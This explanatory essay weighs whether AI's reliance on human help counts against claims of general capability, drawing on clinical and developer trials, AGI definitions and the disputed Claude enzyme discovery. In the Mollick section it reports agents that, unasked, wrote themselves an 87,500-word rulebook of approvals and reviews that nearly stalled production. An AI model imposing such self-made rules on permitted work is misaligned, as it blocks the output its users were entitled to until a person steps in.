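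Radiologists have also given AI output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them, yet its help did not improve their performance on average.

People also rely on AI too much, sometimes in the same group that relies on it too little. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors trusted a wrong output from a reasoning model in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. They made fewer of these errors with an agent that used tools whose results they could verify. Telling doctors to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so they need a way to tell good output from bad.

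A trial with a newer model suggests that doctors can add something. In a 2026 update to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Doctors with GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models alone. They averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case when they used the assistant at all, and they left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations alone, because each contained useful items the other lacked.

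The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' shortfall. Plans lost points for leaving out appropriate actions, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. For example, a busy doctor may not write down that the patient should come back if symptoms get worse, while a chatbot almost certainly will.

None of these trials covers a doctor's whole job. Clinicians selected and summarised the cases beforehand, so the trials didn't test questioning a confused patient, noticing a limp or deciding which test results to include. They are evidence that a person can be unnecessary, or even harmful, in reasoning from a summary that a clinician has already written.

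### Developers who were slower, then refused to stop

In software development, AI slowed down experienced developers in a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to a later update (METR, 2026), tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

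Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to speed them up. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, they lost time steering the AI, waiting for it, and finding and fixing its errors. If this added work takes longer than the typing and thinking the AI saves, the developer ends up slower even when the AI's code is usable.

The programmer Simon Willison suggested that the developers were slower because they were still learning to use the tools. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that more than 90% of them already had reasonable experience prompting language models, and that other studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience. The slowdown may have had more to do with the work itself, since these developers had a good knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked.

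Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with 57 developers, including 10 from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

The estimates are probably too low, because the developers who valued AI most were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes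 that recent models probably speed developers up considerably, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a relatively unimportant interactive dashboard that would have taken days. Even the lower figures may be inflated. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

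The slowdown and the later speed-up are both measures of uplift. Neither trial included an agent working alone, so neither the 2025 result nor the later refusals show whether AI could have done the work without the developers. An agent that slows an expert down by asking for attention every few minutes might do better working alone, or it might produce nothing usable.

### When another AI can do the checking

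A person's involvement in a task does not show that the person is needed. If a hospital requires a doctor to handle every case, its records will show a doctor on every case, whether the doctors improve the results, worsen them or make no difference.

Even where checking improves the results, the checker need not be a person. Wu and colleagues had an AI model revise its own medical plan, revise another model's plan, or combine plans that other models had written independently. The extra models did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, probably because their mistakes overlapped less. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index also improved the work it reviewed.

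AI critics can share blind spots with the system they check, and people can share some of them too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that human and machine judgements can go wrong together because both rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. A person adds most as a checker when they know something the AI doesn't, such as what the client said on the phone, or can test the result in a way the AI can't.

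People and AI can also contribute without either having to judge the other. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, a formula gave equal weight to the AI's estimated probability and a senior clinician's confidence. The combination was 98.1% accurate, compared with 97% for the AI and 96.8% for the clinicians. A difference of one point is slight evidence with only 100 cases, but the method stops a clinician from dismissing a correct AI reading outright.

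Based on the radiologist study, one of its researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, proposed dividing the cases between the AI and clinicians instead. The AI's advice had helped most when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, and had made readings worse when the AI was uncertain. Under his proposal, the AI would read the scans it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. This depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If it is, radiologists could stop reviewing the scans on which they are most likely to overrule a correct answer and spend the time on the scans the AI is most likely to get wrong.

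## How do definitions of general AI count human help?

AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do is usually called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), but researchers and companies define it differently. Under some definitions, a system that needs a person's help on most jobs can't be AGI, while under others that help makes little or no difference to whether the system qualifies.

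*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Gubrud applied it to systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation where "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed", which suggests that they would replace people.

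### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Of the main definitions, this one counts human help most directly against a system. If an architect has to redraw a wall in most of a system's floor plans, the system isn't highly autonomous at that work, however good its renders are.

"Highly" is weaker than "fully", so a system could presumably ask a client the occasional question and still qualify. It is less clear whether a system qualifies if it could do the work alone but the law requires an architect's signature. Morris and colleagues object that a definition based on economic value seems to require people to use the system, which they may decline to do for legal, ethical or social reasons. Morris and colleagues would count what a system could do, whether or not people allow it to.

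The Charter also requires AI to outperform humans, whereas an AI can pass a project in the Remote Labor Index by matching the professional. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd interprets the Charter's definition to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. OpenAI now gives AGI less prominence. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Sam Altman published in 2026 are less about a future AGI and more about present-day issues.

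### Autonomy on a separate scale

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, rate a system on how well it performs and on how wide a range of non-physical tasks it can do. They grade autonomy separately, by how people and the system divide the work. They also estimate which way of working each level of general AI is likely to make practical:

| Level | Performance on most tasks | Likely way of working |
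|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Consultant: the AI does substantial work when a person calls on it |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Collaborator: the person and the AI work as equals |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile | Expert: the AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does sub-tasks |
| Virtuoso AGI | At least the 99th percentile | Agent: the AI works autonomously |
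| Superintelligence | Better than everyone | Agent: the AI works autonomously |

Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many existing definitions, and they expect a system at that level to work alongside people. They match OpenAI's definition to Virtuoso AGI, two levels higher. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that no level of performance or generality in Morris and colleagues' framework requires autonomy.

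Some requests for help even count in a system's favour. Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for help as a skill that general AI must have. An agent shows this skill when it notices a conflict between the scan and the photographs and asks the client about it. The Remote Labor Index can't reward this because its agents have instructions not to ask questions.

The ability still has to belong to the system. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that passes small tasks to human workers, can handle a wide range of work, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0, "No AI". A system that asks a person one good question is clearly different from one that hands over the whole job. Mixed tasks fall between the two, and their framework has no rule for how much of a job the person may do.

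The rating then depends on what counts as a task. If reading the scan, drawing the plan and rendering the bathroom are separate tasks, a system can do well on most of them and badly on one. If the whole project is one task, that weakness can make the system fail it. Morris and colleagues want tests to resemble real-world work that people value, which favours testing whole projects. They don't specify which tasks to include or what share a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%.

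### Testing abilities instead of jobs

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a theory psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and weights each at 10%. A system is AGI if it scores 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
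| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

A system can need a person's help on a job and still qualify under this definition, because the tests contain no jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation. It leaves out specialised professional know-how, so even a system that scores 100% might, like a well-educated historian, be unable to draw an acceptable floor plan. The two kinds of measurement can give very different results. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten abilities, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index finished 2.5% of its projects.

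Help from software can matter more than help from people. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid web search in some of their tests, and they regard search tools and very long prompts as ways to hide a poor memory. In the Remote Labor Index, both would be part of the scaffold. An agent could therefore finish many jobs without human help and still fall short of AGI under their definition.

Other terms describe systems that don't need human help. *Recursive AI* could carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and *Replacement AI* could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Someone who means that AI can't yet replace workers is making a claim about Replacement AI.

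Adding up the ten scores can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with a total of 90% that can't store any new memories, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the scores combine. It uses the generalised mean

((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/*p*)

where each *s* is the score on one ability and a lower *p* makes weak scores count for more. Suppose that a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth. With *p* = 1, the ordinary average, it gets 91%. With *p* = −1, it gets 53%. The lower figure is closer to how mixed tasks behave, since one weak step can spoil a job.

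*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is a later framework that also lists cognitive abilities. It criticises existing efforts for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. Tests that fixed both problems would still measure abilities rather than finished work.

### Achieving goals in many environments

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence more abstractly, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Todd credits them with making the concept of AGI more precise, although they did not set out to define it. Legg later helped to write *Levels of AGI*.

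Their measure gives an agent *π* the score

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. If one environment takes ten more bits to describe than another, it has about a thousandth of the weight.

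*Universal Intelligence* (2007) has no separate term for autonomy in its definition, because performing well across many environments "is all that matters". How a person's help affects the score depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary of the agent. If the client is part of the environment, asking them a question is one more way to reach the goal. If the evaluator treats the architect and the AI as a single agent, the score measures assisted performance. To find out what the AI can do without the architect, the evaluator has to test it in environments that contain no architect.

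Where the boundary of the agent is drawn matters for software as well as human help. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. No person helped in either case, but the two scores would support quite different descriptions of the agent.

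Legg and Hutter's measure can't be used to decide whether any current system is AGI. It produces a score but sets no threshold for AGI, and as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out, it is only a theoretical definition that can't evaluate real agents directly. Even in theory, it would be a poor guide to mixed work, because it gives little weight to tasks that take a long description. Failing at one such task, like redesigning a bathroom, would hardly affect the score.

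### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, applies a more practical definition to a current model. It requires an AI to be "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that someone can do with a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of those jobs.

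By this definition, Mollick judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or *jagged AGI*, meaning that it is often as good as an expert but well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

Fable did well on some of the tests with hardly any help. Mollick asked it to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, and there seemed to be no public instructions for doing so. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

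Another test was to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had come up with the plan. Fable put the plan's chance of success at 20% to 40%.

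Mollick stopped the test before the business opened, partly out of concern that it would take customers' money and give them nothing good in return. Mollick thought a few hours of human work a week would probably have filled the gap. Three hours a week would be about 40 times the 20 minutes a month in the brief. But the estimate is a guess about a business that never ran, and Mollick would also have doubted a human who promised so much with so little supervision.

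The third test was a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable covered 35 major works, while AI critics reviewed the text and fact-checkers compared it with the sources. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the poems' rhythm and word choice without reference to what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, and Fable then fixed it within minutes.

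Mollick wondered whether these came from differences in taste, a poorly specified request or weaknesses in the AI. The joyless version looks like a weakness, because Mollick had asked for something fun that would not punish the student. The bells are more a matter of taste.

In longer projects, Fable had trouble stopping. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the technology outlet 新智元, describes a research paper that grew to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and cut nothing. In another project, teams of agents had built 328 three-dimensional worlds when Mollick told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had. Without being asked, the agents wrote themselves a rulebook that reached 204 sections and 87,500 words within 12 days. Each new world then needed approval of its concept, a review by three AI judges and a full check of its code,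 which took about a day.

The AI critics found faults and patched them, but none checked whether the work had become too long, repetitive or dull. Mollick had a separate team of agents review the process, and output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day. AI could therefore repair the process, but only after a person had noticed the problem. Mollick partly blames his own vague instruction.

Mollick's definition doesn't mention autonomy, but human help still affects whether an AI meets it. According to 新智元, Mollick thinks a large part of expertise is knowing when one's work isn't good enough. An AI that relies on a person for that judgement lacks some of the expertise, even if it does everything else alone.

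### The view that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, answer yes in their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They say current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once people clear up some confusions, compare AI fairly with humans and avoid treating human intelligence as the only kind (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

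An extract on the website Briefly lists some of their evidence. In a Turing test, where judges hold text conversations and guess who is human, the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Language models have also won gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped leading mathematicians prove theorems, and produced scientific hypotheses that experiments then supported.

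This is evidence of broad ability, though some of it comes from work that AI did with people. Mathematicians took part in the proofs, and an experiment has to confirm a hypothesis. That doesn't undermine Chen and colleagues' conclusion, because a person can be intelligent and still work with others. But none of these results shows that a system can finish a typical mixed project.

An earlier argument relied even more on breadth. According to Morris and colleagues, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss many topics, do many tasks, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that a system isn't yet good enough if it can attempt almost anything but is often wrong.

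Business leaders have made the claim with less explanation. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips that trained the model, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society notes that neither of them gave a definition or a test. If Brockman meant the Charter's definition, Epoch's tests are evidence against the claim, since Astra did not meet the standard for an employee on any task.

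Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded that AGI had not arrived under the most prominent definitions. The models of the time were worse than almost everyone at work lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. That is now partly out of date. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 has since directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system, although this was a software project and didn't involve arranging for people to do physical work.

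Todd also rejects the argument that the models are intelligent enough and lack only the right scaffold. Some of the gaps look like missing skills, and even if a scaffold would be enough, AGI won't exist until someone builds it. Todd prefers a human-level standard because an AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce.

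### One system under each definition

A hypothetical system matches the top 10% of professionals on nine of ten kinds of step but is poor at the tenth, judging whether a result suits its purpose. Most mixed projects need that judgement, so the system finishes only 20% of them alone. No law requires a person to take part, but when one supplies the judgement, the person and the system together finish 90%.

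| Definition | What decides the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most paid work, with a high degree of autonomy | Not AGI |
| Levels of AGI, with each step as a task | Rank among skilled adults on most steps | Expert AGI, if it can also learn new tasks and knows when to ask for help |
| Levels of AGI, with each project as a task | Rank among skilled adults on most whole projects | Emerging AGI at most |
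| Hendrycks and colleagues | Scores on ten cognitive abilities | AGI only if it scores 100% despite the weak step |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all environments, with simple ones counting most | A score, but no pass mark |
| Mollick | Quality compared with most experts on most computer tasks | "Almost", or jagged AGI |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad evidence of human-level ability | Probably AGI |

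The system and its success rates are the same in every row. Even within *Levels of AGI*, its rating changes by at least two levels depending on whether an evaluator counts steps or projects. Two people could therefore agree on the framework and every test result but disagree about whether the system is an expert or a beginner.

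## Does needing a human count against a claim of general capability?

The argument against calling current AI generally capable is that it succeeds on mixed tasks mainly with human help, while a generally capable system would do them alone. The evidence supports the first premise for some kinds of work but not others. The second premise is too strict, because hardly any professional works alone either, but a fairer version of it still counts against today's models.

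### What test scores leave out

Whether AI mostly fails without help depends on the work. Fable 5.2 still fails about three in five freelance projects, and no model has met Epoch's standard for an employee. But the best models score about 75% on the banking, consulting and law tasks in APEX-Agents. Someone defending the premise can reply that such scores overstate how well AI would do the actual job, because tests leave out much of the context, the judgement, and the need to notice one's own mistakes.

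Programming gives an idea of how much tests can miss. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and a program tests the fixes. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass. A fix can remove a bug and still be badly organised or ignore the project's conventions. But METR's warning is about agents "without more elicitation or human feedback". Elicitation means getting more out of a model with better prompts and tools, so some of the rejected fixes may have needed those rather than a person.

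The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar point about law in a 2025 presentation for the World Bank. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability, reliability and real-world use. A system is capable of a task if it can do it at all, and reliable if it does it nearly every time. Real-world use also requires someone to build a product around the model and organisations to change how they work. This can take years, and a person may still be doing a job only because it hasn't happened yet.

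In *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan try to measure the gap between capability and reliability. They argue that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability and even a good definition of it. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 500 benchmark runs. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, accuracy had improved substantially over 18 months but reliability only modestly. Agents often failed when they repeated a task, with consistency scores between 30% and 75%, and they were especially poor at detecting when they were wrong. The study dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the models that have done best since.

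Suppose an employer has two AI agents that each succeed on 70% of tasks. The erratic one has a 70% chance of success on every task, while the steady one always succeeds on seven of ten kinds of task and always fails on the other three. If the erratic agent tries a task five times, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. The employer can give the steady agent the seven kinds of task it always completes and stop checking them, but must check the erratic agent's work every time.

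One objection is that an unreliable agent still has the ability, since it couldn't succeed at a complicated job by luck. If it can easily check whether it has succeeded, it can keep trying until it does, as with a proof in Lean. This argument works well in mathematics but is weaker for a floor plan, where the agent may not know that it has put a wall in the wrong place. In that case, unreliability is a reason to keep a person in the job, but not evidence that the agent can't do it.

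### A worker who never learns the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel attributes much of the need for human help to AI's lack of *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving through experience. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz quotes Patel's argument that large companies are holding back because it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs" (large language models), partly because they lack this ability, and not because managers are stodgy.

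In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) mentions a common view that new employees take six months or more to become productive on balance. By then, they know how the organisation works and which mistakes to avoid. A model doesn't improve this way, so a person has to keep supplying the same context and correcting the same mistakes. Written notes help, but Patel doubts that they can pass on a skill. Relying on them would be like teaching the saxophone by having one beginner try it, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to the next beginner.

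A model can hold its experience in two places, and Patel sees a difficulty with both:

- **The context window** holds whatever the model can draw on during a session. Models learn quickly from it, but it takes up a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an older open model that Patel uses as an example, needs 320 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word). An hour of video takes about a million tokens. A thousand hours of watching someone work, or about six months, would therefore take 320 terabytes without compression.
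- **The weights** are the numbers that training adjusts. They are far more compact, at about 0.075 bits per token of training data in the same model, but adjusting them takes many examples. The coding tool Cursor has a model that learns from use, but it learns one thing, which edits users accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. No single office produces that much data about how it works.

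Patel doesn't think this limit will last. One promising method is *on-policy self-distillation*, which trains the original model to make the predictions it would make with a whole session's experience in its context. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, a model might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and learn from the weeks that went well.

Others expect the problem to matter less. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research brings learning in the weights closer than people commonly assume. Such learning may also be unnecessary if context windows grow large enough to hold six months of work. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context. Mowshowitz replies to Patel that once someone has figured out how to make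 AI do a task, "it's done". Every later run can use what that person learned, whereas each new employee has to learn the job again.

Patel's case is stronger than an argument from human help alone because it identifies something the system lacks, which would count against a claim of general capability even if nobody were helping. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which didn't involve finishing a job. But that lack can't explain every failure. Projects in the Remote Labor Index come with complete briefs, and a competent freelancer could draw the walls in the right place without first spending six months with the client.

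### Giving both sides the same help

Few people would count as generally capable if that meant working alone. An architect gets a brief, asks colleagues for advice, and has someone look over the drawings. A fair comparison would give the AI system and the professional the same files, chance to ask questions, and round of comments. Most tests of autonomous performance don't do this. UpBench's agents completed more jobs after a round of expert comments, so ordinary feedback would probably have fixed some of the failures on tests that allow only one attempt.

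However, professionals get this help from other people. An architecture firm can supply its own advice and reviewers, so anyone claiming that AI can do most of the work people do should allow help from other AI agents but not from a human colleague. In Mollick's projects, which came close to this arrangement, large teams of agents reviewed one another's work, but a person had to notice that the agents' rulebook had nearly halted production.

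A more defensible version of the premise is that a generally capable system would do most such tasks with no more human help than a competent professional needs. Asking the client which bathroom fittings they like wouldn't count against the system, but relying on the client to find the misplaced wall would.

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which needed manual intervention. A strict test of autonomous performance would count that as a failure, although many junior developers would have needed more help. The amount of help can also be a poor guide to its importance, since one small correction may decide whether the app is published at all.

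Sometimes the human makes up for access or tools that the agent lacks. Anthropic compares biology's databases to a city whose streets were not designed for cars. It says coding agents have advanced faster partly because software projects have standard interfaces and complete records of changes, while biological data sit in fragile systems that all work differently. If an agent fails because it lacks a password that a biologist has, the failure isn't evidence about its ability. But biologists manage to use the same awkward databases, and working with awkward tools is part of most jobs.

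A poor scaffold, the software around a model, can hide ability in the same way, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Todd objects that AGI won't exist until someone builds the right scaffold. He is correct about what an employer can use today, but his objection is no evidence of what the model could do with a better scaffold.

Legal requirements and caution are even weaker evidence, because they can apply however good the work is. But people sometimes make such rules because of real failures. If the people behind a rule would drop it once the system's record improved, the rule is partly a judgement about the system's reliability.

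### When the system gets credit for people's work

The opposite error is to credit an AI system with work that people did by writing the prompt, choosing among its outputs, or supplying unpublished ideas. This help is easy to miss because much of it comes before the system starts or after it stops.

In an Anthropic project, Claude designed proteins that bind to chosen targets. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, the company gave it a protocol of roughly 16,000 words, established protein-design software, and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. People also picked the targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that two came from recent competitions so that Claude couldn't rely on successful designs it had seen before. The protocol, however, would fill about 50 pages of a book and could contain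 a good deal of expertise. To find out how much Claude added, someone could give the same protocol and software to a biologist who had never designed a protein, or give Claude a one-page brief.

A dispute in autumn 2026 was about the same issue. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery in viruses that infect bacteria, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, as an unusual pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

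Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a 21-hour search of DNA data by about 950 Claude agents. The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. In one family, the enzyme's gene sat beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic believes Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly.

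Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that account. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. The team had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it for research, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports. Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and thinks it more likely that people gave the search more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

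Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. No public evidence contradicts this, but Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's.

Whether Claude found the system alone doesn't depend on who found it first. A student who proves a known theorem without having seen the proof has still proved it. Likewise, if Claude had never encountered the Copenhagen team's work, finding the same repeats would be as good evidence of its ability as finding them first. If the team's ideas had reached Claude through training or a prompt, part of the credit would belong to the team. The transcripts support Anthropic's account of how Claude spotted the repeats. They can't show everything that influenced what it looked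 for, but any textbook account of CRISPR would suggest that odd repeats deserve a closer look.

People clearly did some of the later work. According to the technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the search ran "without human intervention", but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Scientists also did all the laboratory work. Amodei said Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". If the scientists also had to recognise which of the 20 reports was worth pursuing, they made a further and potentially large contribution.

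Biologists also disagreed about whether finding a pattern amounts to a discovery. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports one biologist's view that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Nobody yet knows what this cluster does. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin called such AI systems good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and pointed out that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought there had been a real shift, because the agents took a broad direction and judged for themselves what mattered in the data.

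On the available evidence, Claude did the search and noticed the pattern without help. People set up the project, directed the follow-up and ran the experiments. The find is therefore good evidence that AI can do one demanding step of biological research alone, but not that it can do the whole job.

### Will messy work follow clean work?

Even a real dependence on people may not last, so a person's presence in a job today is weak evidence of a permanent limit on AI. Earlier in 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before, and by the end of November a proof existed. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed the evidence on AI timelines in July, writes that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking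 the profession" two months later.

The best reply is that some gaps close more slowly than others. Mathematics and coding are clean tasks, with clear goals and results that can be checked quickly. Messy tasks have vague goals, hidden context, other people involved, and results that may take months to judge. Wiblin considers the nature of the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI.

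According to Patel, AI companies are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings will learn general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. It could then use those skills on work that nobody can simulate. Patel calls this "an open empirical question" but has two reasons for doubt.

*Computer use*, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites, has progressed slowly, even though its results are often easy to check, such as whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop. Training must therefore require more than checkable results. The task must also be what Patel calls "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the agent can try it from the same starting point. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.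 Developers can get round this by building replicas of common programs, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build them well. But nobody can build an accurate replica of a court case, an election or a new company's first five years.

The other is a remark by Amodei that models may do worse with long contexts if developers train them on shorter ones. Patel argues that if skills don't carry over fully from short tasks to long ones, they may not carry over from office exercises to running a business. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

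The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index partly supports the optimists, because its projects need a lot of computer use and are very different from proofs and programming puzzles. But the projects come with complete briefs and use software that developers can copy, so they don't test the kind of work that Patel thinks is hardest to train for. Results are weaker on less clearly specified work, such as Epoch's tasks, though METR has seen models get better at designing evaluations.

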